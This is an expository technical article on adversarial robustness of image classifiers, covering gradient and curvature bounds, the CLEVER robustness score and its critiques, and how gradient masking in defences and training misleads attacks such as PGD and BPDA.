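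A smoother activation is not always better, though. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation bends in adversarially trained networks. Robust accuracy peaked when the activation's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell on either side. They attribute the drop below that range to networks being too close to linear to fit the data well.

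In the ImageNet study, gradient size also tracked robustness across existing models. Three ordinary networks had average $\ell_1$ loss gradients between 2,408 and 3,892, and AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of all three to 0%. Three adversarially trained networks had averages between 34 and 57, and those with smaller gradients were more robust. For the adversarially trained Swin network, the average was 11 on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 where it succeeded. Part of this difference must come from the factor $1 - p_y$ in the loss gradient, which is larger for images that the network classifies with little confidence.

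### Where equal gradients hide different curvature

Adversarial training still beat the gradient penalty by 4.5 points at 4/255. Gradient size at the unmodified images does not explain the gap, because the average $\ell_2$ norm of the loss gradient was 0.31 for both networks. The curvature there, relative to the gradient, was also nearly the same (2.15 for the penalised network and 2.17 for the adversarially trained one).

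Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss of both networks along the short path from each image towards its attacked version. Gradient size and curvature rose faster in the penalised network than in the other. The researchers suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to the unmodified images, the only places where the penalty applied. In the curvature bound, $H$ must likewise hold over the whole region an attacker can reach.

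In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) derived the same lower bound for the loss by treating it as a quadratic function near the input. They then took an ordinary ResNet-18 and trained it further on DeepFool examples from CIFAR-10, which sharply reduced the curvature of the loss. When the loss is nearly linear, one large step raises it almost as much as twenty small ones, so the gap between weak and strong attacks nearly closed. At an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under single-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

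Low curvature might have been only a by-product of that training, so they penalised it directly. Their method, called CURE, adds the term

$$\|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $z$ is a direction given by the signs of the gradient, and $h$ is a small step. The term is zero if the gradient stays the same along the step, however long that gradient is. The step is finite for a reason. In a ReLU network the logits have zero second derivative almost everywhere, so curvature at a single point would miss the jumps.

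Twenty epochs of further training with CURE raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. On a larger network, CURE reached 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. CURE does not train on adversarial examples, so the gain supports the view that lower curvature itself contributes to robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that effects beyond second order, or poorly chosen settings, could account for the remaining gap.

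They also tested the larger network for gradient masking. PGD with 100 steps lowered its accuracy only slightly, to 41.1%. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs instead of computing them directly, left accuracy at 44.5%. The tests predate AutoAttack, which might find more adversarial examples.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, applied a related idea at a larger scale, penalising departures from linearity near the training images. Their ImageNet network kept 47% accuracy under a strong attack with perturbations of up to 4/255.

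### The shape of the decision boundary

The bound uses the curvature of the margin as a function of the input, which is different from the curvature of the decision boundary itself. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary in CIFAR-10 networks with either ordinary or adversarial training. For each of 100 test images, they used an attack to find the nearest boundary point, then the nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. They computed curvature at ten boundary points for each of 50 of these images, using ResNet-50 networks with a smooth activation function.

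Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the inputs and flattened it. With perturbations of $\ell_2$ length 0.25 in the nearest direction, accuracy was 1.9% for the ordinary network and 79.9% for the adversarially trained one. The ordinary network's boundary was also close in many other directions. Even in the tenth direction, its accuracy at that length was 10.5%, so a single gradient direction describes only a small part of its weakness.

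Paiton and colleagues report a positive correlation between vulnerability and boundary curvature. The difference in curvature between the two kinds of training was clearest in the directions that the attack found, and much weaker in random directions. Every boundary point curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, and near adversarial examples the ordinary network's boundary curved away on average, so high curvature did not mean that the boundary bulged towards the image.

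The CURE results are consistent with the bound but do not test it. The study compares training methods that change distance and curvature together, so it cannot show that one causes the other. A flat boundary also does not guarantee that the margin changes linearly with distance from it. The margin $d^3$ from the previous section has a flat boundary, yet the distance estimated from its gradient is off by a factor of three.

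### Why robust models' gradients point at the boundary

The gradient's direction matters as well as its magnitude, because an attacker needs to know which way to move the input. The shortest $\ell_2$ path to a smooth boundary runs along the boundary's normal at the nearest point. The gradient at the input is a good guide if it points along that normal.

In a ReLU network this often fails. The network is linear within each region, so the gradient at an input is perpendicular to the boundary that the region's linear function would give if it extended everywhere. If the real boundary lies in another region, its normal can be quite different from the gradient. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, point to iterative attacks outperforming FGSM as a sign that this is common.

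They prove that if the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the gradient at the input differs from the normal at the nearest boundary point by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the two points. Here the normal is scaled to the length of the gradient at the boundary, and $\lambda$ corresponds to $H$. With $m = 1$, $g = 2$ and $H = 1$, the boundary is at most 0.59 away, so the gradient can turn by at most about 17 degrees between the input and the boundary. With $H = 10$, the boundary is at least 0.29 away, and the gradient can change by 2.9 or more, which exceeds its own length, so the theorem no longer restricts its direction.

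Wang and colleagues then compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at the closest adversarial example they could find. On CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ difference was 59.96 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.23 for an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, it was 8.48 for the ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones.

These figures probably overstate the improvement in alignment. Robust networks tend to have shorter gradients, and the difference between two short vectors is small even if they point in different directions. Dividing all the logits by 50 would also shrink the difference fiftyfold without changing any gradient's direction. The angle between the two gradients would be a fairer measure. The comparison also uses the gradient of one class's score, whereas the normal to a boundary between two classes is the gradient of the difference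 between their scores.

The direction of greatest sensitivity can also differ from the direction to the boundary. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) trains networks against perturbations along their most sensitive directions, without using the label, and notes that these only approximate the directions to the boundary.

### Conditions for trusting a small gradient

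For an attacker with a limit $\varepsilon$, the bound gives a direct test. The label is safe if

$$m > g\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}H\varepsilon^2.$$

The first term on the right depends on the gradient and the second on curvature. With $g = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first term is 0.2. The second is 0.05 at $H = 10$ but 5 at $H = 1000$. A smaller gradient therefore indicates a safer input when $H\varepsilon$ is well below $2g$ everywhere within the perturbation limit and the inputs being compared have similar margins. The gradient must also be the gradient of the margin, measured in the dual of the attacker's norm, and free of rounding errors.

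Training a network to have small gradients can break these conditions. If the penalty applies to the loss gradient, the network can reduce the penalty just by enlarging its logits. A network can also become flat at the training images and steep just beyond them. With $m = 1$, $g = 0.01$ and $H = 1000$, the first-order estimate is 100 units, but the boundary may be only 0.045 away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that training for small gradients can produce masking. Gomes found signs of masking in a model trained with clipped gradients.

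A gradient penalty can thus produce either real robustness or masking, and the gradient norm alone cannot show which. Finlay checked penalised networks with gradient-free attacks and certified bounds, and found no masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked the penalised ImageNet network with adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network, which left accuracy at 63.6%. PGD on the penalised network's own gradients lowered it to 54%, so those gradients were more effective for finding its errors. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only another 0.02 points.

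## Sampling gradients around an input: the CLEVER score

One way to detect a network that is flat at an image but steep nearby is to measure the gradient at many points around the image and use the steepest slope. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known score of this kind, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). CLEVER estimates a distance within which no adversarial example exists, without running an attack.

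### From a slope limit to a score

Take the logit difference $g(x) = z_c(x) - z_j(x)$ between the predicted class $c$ and a rival $j$. Let $L$ be the largest dual norm of its gradient anywhere within a distance $R$ of the input $x_0$. This is the local Lipschitz constant, and the rival cannot overtake the predicted class within

$$\min\left\{\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\; R\right\}.$$

The bound is capped at $R$ because $L$ limits slopes only inside the ball. It is the first-order distance estimate with the slope at the input replaced by the steepest slope in the ball, so it needs no separate limit on curvature. Weng and colleagues prove that it holds for both smooth and ReLU networks.

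The hard part is finding $L$, which CLEVER estimates by sampling:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly at random from the ball around the input, with $R = 5$.
2. Compute the gradient of $g$ at each point and take its dual norm.
3. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 norms.
4. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and use its upper end point as the estimate of $L$.
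6. Divide $g(x_0)$ by this estimate, and report 5 if the result is larger than 5.

For a score that covers every rival class, one repeats the procedure for each rival and keeps the smallest result.

The fifth step comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the rescaled maximum of many independent draws settles into a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end $a$:

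$$G(y) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{s}\right] \quad \text{for } y < a,$$

where $b$ sets the scale and $s$ the shape. The fit can place $a$ above every sampled value, to allow for slopes that the samples missed.

The theory does not strictly apply to ReLU networks. Their gradient is piecewise constant and has only finitely many possible lengths, as Weng and colleagues show for one hidden layer. With enough samples, the maximum equals the largest of these lengths, so it has no smooth limiting distribution. The support for the fit is therefore empirical. For every network they tried, a goodness-of-fit test failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution on at least 93% of images. But the test compares the fitted curve with the 500 maxima, so it cannot check the curve's end point, which lies beyond the data.

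The full procedure computes 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class. Weng and colleagues measured 5.0 seconds per batch for a ResNet-50, so the full procedure would take about 42 minutes on one graphics card of the time. They found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave similar scores.

### Why an estimated bound is not a bound

Dividing by the true $L$ gives a proven lower bound on the boundary distance, but CLEVER estimates $L$ from sampled slopes. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, a short reply by Goodfellow, notes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The largest sampled slope can be lower than $L$ but never higher, and dividing by a slope that is too low makes the computed distance too large. The Weibull fit may correct this error, leave part of it, or overshoot, and the score doesn't show which happened, so it can't guarantee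 a minimum distance.

Even in the original experiments, some CLEVER scores exceeded the length of a perturbation that succeeded, which a true lower bound can never do. For one MNIST network, with the least likely class as the target, the average $\ell_2$ score was 3.312, while Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on the same images with an average length of 2.349. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the runner-up class as the target, the figures were 0.599 and 0.262. On the ImageNet network Inception-v3, the $\ell_2$ score exceeded the attack's distance for up to 25% of images, though Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet the share was at most 4%, and no ImageNet image had an $\ell_\infty$ score above the attack's distance.

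Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, measured the error in CLEVER's estimate of $L$ on networks small enough to compute $L$ exactly. On networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, the estimate was 37% too low on average, an error that makes the distance about 1.6 times too long. The largest slope in a plain random sample was 42% too low, so the extreme-value fit corrected little of the sampling error. On networks with ten inputs and synthetic data, the estimate was 28% too high, so the score understates robustness.

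They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation of $L$ for every ReLU network under the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. More samples or a better fit may help on particular networks, but neither can efficiently turn the score into a guarantee for all of them.

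High dimensionality also makes sampling harder. In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, more than half the volume lies in the outermost 0.03% of the radius. Nearly all of CLEVER's $\ell_2$ samples for a CIFAR-10 image are therefore almost 5 units away, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an ordinary convolutional network's predictions at an average distance of 0.195. The samples also lie in random directions, nearly perpendicular to the one an attacker would choose, so a sample 5 units away typically moves only about 0.09 units along the attacker's direction. Sampling can therefore miss large gradients between an image and its nearest adversarial example.

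### The staircase counterexample

These errors concern ordinary networks. Goodfellow's counterexample shows that gradient masking can make the score wrong by any amount. Take a fragile network $g$ and round every input value up to the next multiple of 1/255 before it enters the network:

$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255x \rceil}{255}.$$

The function $h$ is a staircase with 255 steps per unit. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so if the pixels run from 0 to 1, rounding leaves them unchanged and the predictions stay the same. Rounding also leaves an adversarial image saved in the same format unchanged, so the network still misclassifies it.

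But the gradient is now zero everywhere except at the edges of the steps, and a random sample has no chance of landing on an edge. All 512,000 sampled gradients are therefore zero, as they would be for a constant function. The ratio of margin to slope, taken literally, is infinite, and the score is 5, the highest possible value.

CLEVER assumes a Lipschitz function, but a staircase has jumps and so is not Lipschitz. Goodfellow answers this objection by replacing each jump with a steep linear ramp, which gives the function a finite Lipschitz constant. As the ramps get narrower, the probability that any of a fixed number of samples lands on one approaches zero.

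### How narrow the ramps must be

Goodfellow's illustration uses ramps that take up a fifth of each step, and gives the chance of a zero derivative for a single coordinate. An image has thousands, which changes the result.

Let $q$ be the fraction of each step that is ramp. The ramp has to climb a whole step within that fraction, so its slope is $1/q$. By the chain rule, each component of the gradient of $g$ is multiplied by $1/q$ if its coordinate is on a ramp and by zero otherwise. For a CIFAR-10 image and an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 5, sampling moves each coordinate by about 23 steps, so its position within a step is close to random. The chance that a sample in $d$ dimensions misses every ramp is then

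$$(1-q)^d.$$

At $q = 0.2$ and $d = 3{,}072$, this is about $10^{-298}$. A typical sample has about 614 coordinates on ramps. On average, the squared length of the gradient is multiplied by $q \times 1/q^2 = 1/q = 5$, so its length grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2. The score falls to less than half its original value, which makes the network look more fragile. For an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values, so the factors $q$ and $1/q$ cancel and the score hardly changes.

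The table shows what happens with narrower ramps, for a gradient spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates.

| Ramp fraction $q$ | Chance that one sample misses every ramp | Chance that all 512,000 samples miss | Growth in gradient length when a sample hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10⁻²⁹⁸ | practically 0 | about 2.2 times |
| 1/3,072 | 37% | practically 0 | 55 times or more |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.7% | practically 0 | about 18,000 times |
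| 10⁻¹¹ | almost 100% | 98% | about 2 billion times |

Ramps much narrower than $1/d$ can still be too wide to produce a misleadingly high CLEVER score. At $q = 10^{-6}$, most samples have a zero gradient, but CLEVER keeps the maximum gradient norm from each batch, and a batch of 1,024 samples hits about three ramps. The enormous gradients there push the score almost to zero. For the score to be misleadingly high, $q$ has to be well below $1/(dN)$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $N$ is the total number of samples across all batches. Here that bound is about $6 \times 10^{-10}$.

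At $q = 10^{-11}$ a ramp is about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ wide, far narrower than the gaps between single-precision numbers just below 1. A single-precision network would skip nearly all the ramps and behave like the plain staircase. The ramp version therefore works as a mathematical argument, and could work in double precision, but not with the proportions in the illustration.

Goodfellow also allows the staircase to be placed anywhere in the model. Rounding the logits instead of the pixels removes the dependence on dimension, because only two ramps then matter for each comparison between classes. With $q = 10^{-7}$, the probability that all 512,000 samples miss both ramps is about 90%. Rounding the logits to roughly the nearest 1/255 can change the predicted label only when the top logits were nearly tied.

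In practice, the threat is exact rounding, which needs no ramps. Some defences deliberately reduce an image's colour depth, and all software rounds numbers. Goodfellow points out that a saturated unit's gradient can also round to zero, and that CLEVER does not indicate when this happens. A user therefore cannot tell from a high score whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

### The reply from CLEVER's authors

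Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, answered that these concerns could be "safely eliminated". They note that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. The scores for defensive distillation support this. Distillation raised the average untargeted $\ell_2$ score by 20% on MNIST and 81% on CIFAR-10, while the perturbations needed by Carlini and Wagner's attack grew by 3% and 46%. CLEVER therefore exaggerated the gain in robustness, but by far less than a score based on probability gradients would have.

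They also argue that random sampling is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients around the image. That is reasonable for a flat patch, but a staircase function is flat almost everywhere in the ball, so random samples would still land where the gradient is zero.

For staircases they propose a backward-pass approximation, which applies the rounding when computing the output but ignores it for the gradient. They tested it on 100 ImageNet images with DenseNet-121, once after cutting each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and once after JPEG compression. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 with reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither transformation made the network look more robust. The paper gives no separate attack distances for the transformed networks, so it is unclear whether the lower scores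 reflect a real loss of robustness.

This resolves the counterexample for a user who knows that the network has a rounding layer and that the layer's output stays close to its input. Weng and colleagues say that CLEVER is meant for network designers, who do know this. But Goodfellow had already granted that an informed user could remove the staircase, and Weng and colleagues offer no way to detect masking that the user doesn't know about.

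The repaired score also does not bound the distance for the network with its rounding layer. Cutting the colour depth to 3 bits turns every pixel value from 64 to 95 into 64 and leaves 96 unchanged. Raising a pixel from 95 to 96 then moves the network's input by 32 levels, but the approximation treats it as a change of one level. An attacker who can push many pixels across these rounding boundaries may need a perturbation much smaller than the score.

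The reply also proposes a second-order score, which uses the curvature bound from the previous section with a sampled estimate of $H$. On a small CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations and the least likely class as the target, the average score was 0.057 for the original method and 0.051 for the second-order method, compared with an attack distance of 0.310. Sampling curvature has the same weakness as sampling slopes, and on a staircase function both the sampled slopes and the sampled curvature are zero.

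### CLEVER in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still cite and compute the CLEVER score. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents it as the extreme-value method for estimating local Lipschitz constants, and *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists it among current robustness metrics as an estimate of a lower bound. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) cites CLEVER as an example of work on tighter upper bounds for the local Lipschitz constant, but a sampled estimate is not an upper bound.

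A direct descendant drops the sampling. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, define Quad-CLEVER for object detectors as

$$\frac{2m}{b + \sqrt{b^2 - 2\kappa m}},$$

where $m$ is the detector's margin, $b$ the length of its gradient and $\kappa$ its curvature in the direction of steepest descent, all measured at the input. This is where a parabola fitted at the input reaches zero. Xu and colleagues use it to predict how much computation an attack will need and state that it is not a certified distance. It also fails on a staircase, where both $b$ and $\kappa$ are zero.

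Other recent papers use the name for different quantities. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the CLEVER score as the length of a gradient, without dividing the margin by it, so lower values mean more robustness. Of the paper's four CIFAR-10 networks, the vision transformer had the second-lowest value, yet PGD succeeded against it most often, on 97% of images. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) lists CLEVER as a certified metric but computes the average distance between 100 samples of the same class. This distance is computed without a model, so it would be the same for a robust classifier and a fragile one. Readers therefore need to check which formula each paper used before comparing published CLEVER scores.

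## Models whose gradients mislead

A staircase makes every sampled gradient zero, but gradients can also mislead without being small. Take a model with one input whose logit margin equals the signed distance $d$ to the decision boundary, and add a tiny ripple:

$$m(d) = d + 0.001\,\sin(10{,}000\,d).$$

The ripple changes the margin by at most 0.001, so the boundary moves by at most 0.001. But the gradient, which was 1 everywhere, becomes $1 + 10\cos(10{,}000\,d)$, which ranges from −9 to 11 with an average magnitude of 6.4. It is zero at some points and has the wrong sign at 47% of points, where a small step meant to approach the boundary moves away from it.

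The gradients of this one model are too large, too small or misdirected, depending on where one measures them. Gradient masking includes all three cases, so no single threshold on gradient length can detect it. Athalye and colleagues call masking that follows from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients" and distinguish it from masking that a network learns during training.

### How a defence's design changes gradient length

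Shattered gradients come from steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. A rounding step makes the gradient norm zero, as in the staircase. Numerical instability can also shatter gradients, and then the computed norm can take any value. Athalye and colleagues found this instability in stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off units in the network. Its backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode.

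Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Each backward pass then gives a different gradient $g$, which is the average gradient $\bar g$ plus noise. The expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|_2^2 = \|\bar g\|_2^2 + \text{total variance of the noise}.$$

Suppose the average gradient of a CIFAR-10 classifier has length 1 and the noise in each of the 3,072 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise variance adds up to 7.7, so a single sampled gradient has a length of about 2.9, almost three times that of the average, and points about 70 degrees away from it. Its direction is of little use to an attacker until they average over many samples.

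Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very deep computation. Some defences run a network repeatedly on its own output, so the gradient is computed through what is effectively one extremely deep network. If each of 100 repetitions multiplies the gradient's length by 0.9, the final gradient is about 0.00003 times its original length, while a factor of 1.1 makes it about 14,000 times as long. A small difference between two such defences could therefore make one look almost impossible to attack and the other extremely fragile.

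A gradient of ordinary size can also mislead an attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes imbalanced gradients, where one term of the attack's loss has a much larger gradient than another and so determines the attack's direction. In an attack on the logit margin, for example, the true class's logit might have a much larger gradient than the rival class's. The attack would then use its whole perturbation to lower the true class's logit, even if raising the rival's would have changed the label.

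### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a large machine-learning conference. They chose the papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks completely circumvented six of them.

The main new technique was backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Weng and colleagues also used to repair the CLEVER score. Suppose a defence processes the image with a function $g$ before passing it to a classifier $f$, and $g$ has no useful derivative. The attacker computes the output $f(g(x))$ exactly as the defence does. On the way back, the attacker replaces $g$ with a similar function that does have a derivative. If $g$ changes images only slightly, the identity function is enough:

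$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

The attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the processed image and applies it to the original image. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still makes progress.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so that with ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The defence's inventors had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels. Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a ramp in the backward pass and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

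The encoding combined with adversarial training had appeared to give 80% accuracy, but the new attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues suggest that the model had trained against an attack too weak to prepare it for theirs. In the original results, adversarial examples transferred from another model had already lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the direct attack, which was a warning sign.

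PixelDefend uses a generative model trained on ordinary images to move each input towards a more probable image before classifying it. Its inventors considered a direct attack impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA avoided both problems by treating this step as the identity function when computing gradients, and reduced accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from the reported 46% to 9%.

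An attack can approximate the defence with the identity function in the backward pass, but it must run the actual defence in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the identity in both passes, their attack on PixelDefend failed completely, because it targeted the undefended classifier and did not account for how the defence changes the image.

Defense-GAN, the defence that Athalye and colleagues only partly circumvented, also moves images towards the output of a generative model. Their BPDA attack succeeded on 45% of MNIST images. They showed that the generative model can produce adversarial images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence misses them because it searches imperfectly for the nearest image the model can produce. Its remaining 55% accuracy is therefore partly due to an unreliable search, which is a weak basis for claiming robustness.

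The count of seven also includes a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its inventors did not intend as a defence. Athalye and colleagues defeated it with high-confidence adversarial examples made on the original classifier, without using the detector. Their result for this method is therefore weaker evidence about gradients than its inclusion in the count suggests.

BPDA provides a useful direction for an attack, but the length of its gradient does not measure the defended model's slope. When BPDA approximates the preprocessing step with the identity function, that length is the slope of the undefended classifier at the processed image. A different approximation would give a different length for the same model.

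### A loss that rises and then falls

Masking can also develop during training, without any special step in the model. The clearest case is adversarial training with FGSM, which is popular because it needs only one gradient step per training image. *Fast is better than free* (2020) coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a sudden drop in accuracy under PGD to 0%, even on the training data.

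*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows this in an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Around the thirteenth epoch, accuracy abruptly rose under FGSM and fell under ten-step PGD. Judged by FGSM alone, the network would have seemed much more robust than before.

This happens because FGSM steps straight to the edge of the perturbation limit, and training therefore checks the loss only there. Training can lower that loss by making the whole region safe, or by bending the loss so that it rises near the image and falls again before the edge. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found that the loss in a collapsed network was highest in the middle of the allowed range.

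For example, let $t$ be the fraction of the limit that an attack has used, and let the increase in loss along the FGSM direction be

$$12\,t\,(1-t).$$

The slope at the image is 12, so a full step along the tangent would raise the loss by 12. But a full step leaves the actual loss unchanged, because the curve returns to zero at $t = 1$. Half a step raises it by 3, which cuts the true class's probability to a twentieth of its original value. FGSM misses the halfway point, but PGD can find it by taking smaller steps.

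The gradient is therefore large but useless to a single-step attack. The model is fragile, as its large gradient suggests, but it would appear robust under FGSM. A researcher who used FGSM to validate the gradient norm might conclude that large gradients are harmless.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked local linearity during training and found that it fell sharply when the model collapsed. The same thing happened in a network with a single convolutional layer, so the effect does not require a deep network. The process may also reinforce itself. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) argues that masking makes FGSM's linear approximation unreliable, which leads to more overfitting.

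Gradient length also seems to affect the risk of collapse. In the adaptive step size experiments, larger steps and training on images with larger gradient norms both triggered collapse more easily. One remedy is to penalise curvature during training. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) describes an existing penalty that does this, GradAlign, which encourages the loss to be locally linear.

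### Masking that depends on training settings

Using several attack steps in training reduces this problem but does not always prevent masking. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output and then penalises that change. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with ten-step searches and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The two networks in the table were trained with identical settings except for the random seed.

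| Network | Unmodified images | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The masked network is more accurate than the regular one on unmodified images and under PGD, but only half as accurate under AutoAttack. Researchers who train several networks and keep the one with the best PGD score could therefore favor masked networks.

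How often masking occurred depended on the training settings. Li and colleagues counted a network as masked when its PGD accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points. With a penalty weight of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten networks were masked at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. When the penalty weight was doubled, only one network out of 30 was masked. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they found one masked network out of 18 at a batch size of 256.

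TRADES searches for perturbations that maximize the same quantity it penalizes, so training can reduce the penalty by making the search fail. Li and colleagues saw signs of this during training, when masked networks sometimes classified perturbed training images more accurately than the originals. They also found that the loss surface around the images was jagged. Some masked networks recovered on their own after a difficult batch.

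Li and colleagues imitated this recovery by adding noise to a few training batches whenever they detected masking. Average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as for regular networks. They do not report input gradient norms, so it is unclear whether the norms would have distinguished the masked networks.

Differentially private training can also cause gradient masking. It limits how much each example can affect the network's weights and adds noise to every update, so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning*, studied networks trained this way on MNIST. Some combinations of noise and a high limit on each example's influence produced gradients that were mostly zero, with the rest extremely large.

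The attacks gave conflicting results on one of these networks, the private one. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 1.34 to succeed on every image, compared with 1.20 for an ordinary network of the same design, which suggests a small gain in robustness. But the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded within a distance of 1 on 95.3% of images, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network. The private network was therefore much more fragile than the ordinary one, although PGD also stopped making progress on it after a certain number of steps.

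Boenisch and colleagues measured gradient sizes at one of the network's inner layers, not at the input. If input gradients follow the same pattern, the model would look robust by their median size, which would be zero, but could look fragile by their mean size, which could be very large.

### A classifier trained by reinforcement learning

Zou and colleagues' reward-trained network (June 2026) had masked gradients, even though their average norm was only 10% below the ordinary network's. Half of its guesses during training were completely random. Under PGD, its accuracy was 56%, compared with 5% for the ordinary network.

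That result comes from an unusually large $\ell_2$ limit of 7. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, such a perturbation changes every value by about 32 of 255 brightness levels. By comparison, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average distance of 0.195 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the CLEVER experiments. Zou and colleagues also report smaller limits:

| $\ell_2$ limit | Ordinary network | Reward-trained network |
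|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| 0.5 | 53.9% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 25.4% | 70.1% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 69.1% |
| 3.5 | 14.3% | 65.5% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 60.8% |
| 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% |

The reward-trained network loses only two points of accuracy as the perturbation limit grows from 0.5 to 2. This could mean that few images have a decision boundary at those distances, or that the attack stopped making progress.

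Zou and colleagues' measurements support the second explanation. On the ordinary network, consecutive PGD gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. On the reward-trained network the cosine fell to about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. PGD took 250 steps of length 0.3, and 24 in a straight line would have reached the limit of 7. Steps in unrelated directions would have moved the image only about $0.3 \times \sqrt{250} = 4.7$, and opposing steps would have moved it less.

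The paper also attributes the failure to short gradients, because the gradient norm during the attack was about 0.1 on the reward-trained network and 0.6 on the ordinary one. The unstable gradient direction is a better explanation, because the $\ell_2$ attack rescales every nonzero gradient to length 1 before taking a step, so a short gradient does not shorten the step.

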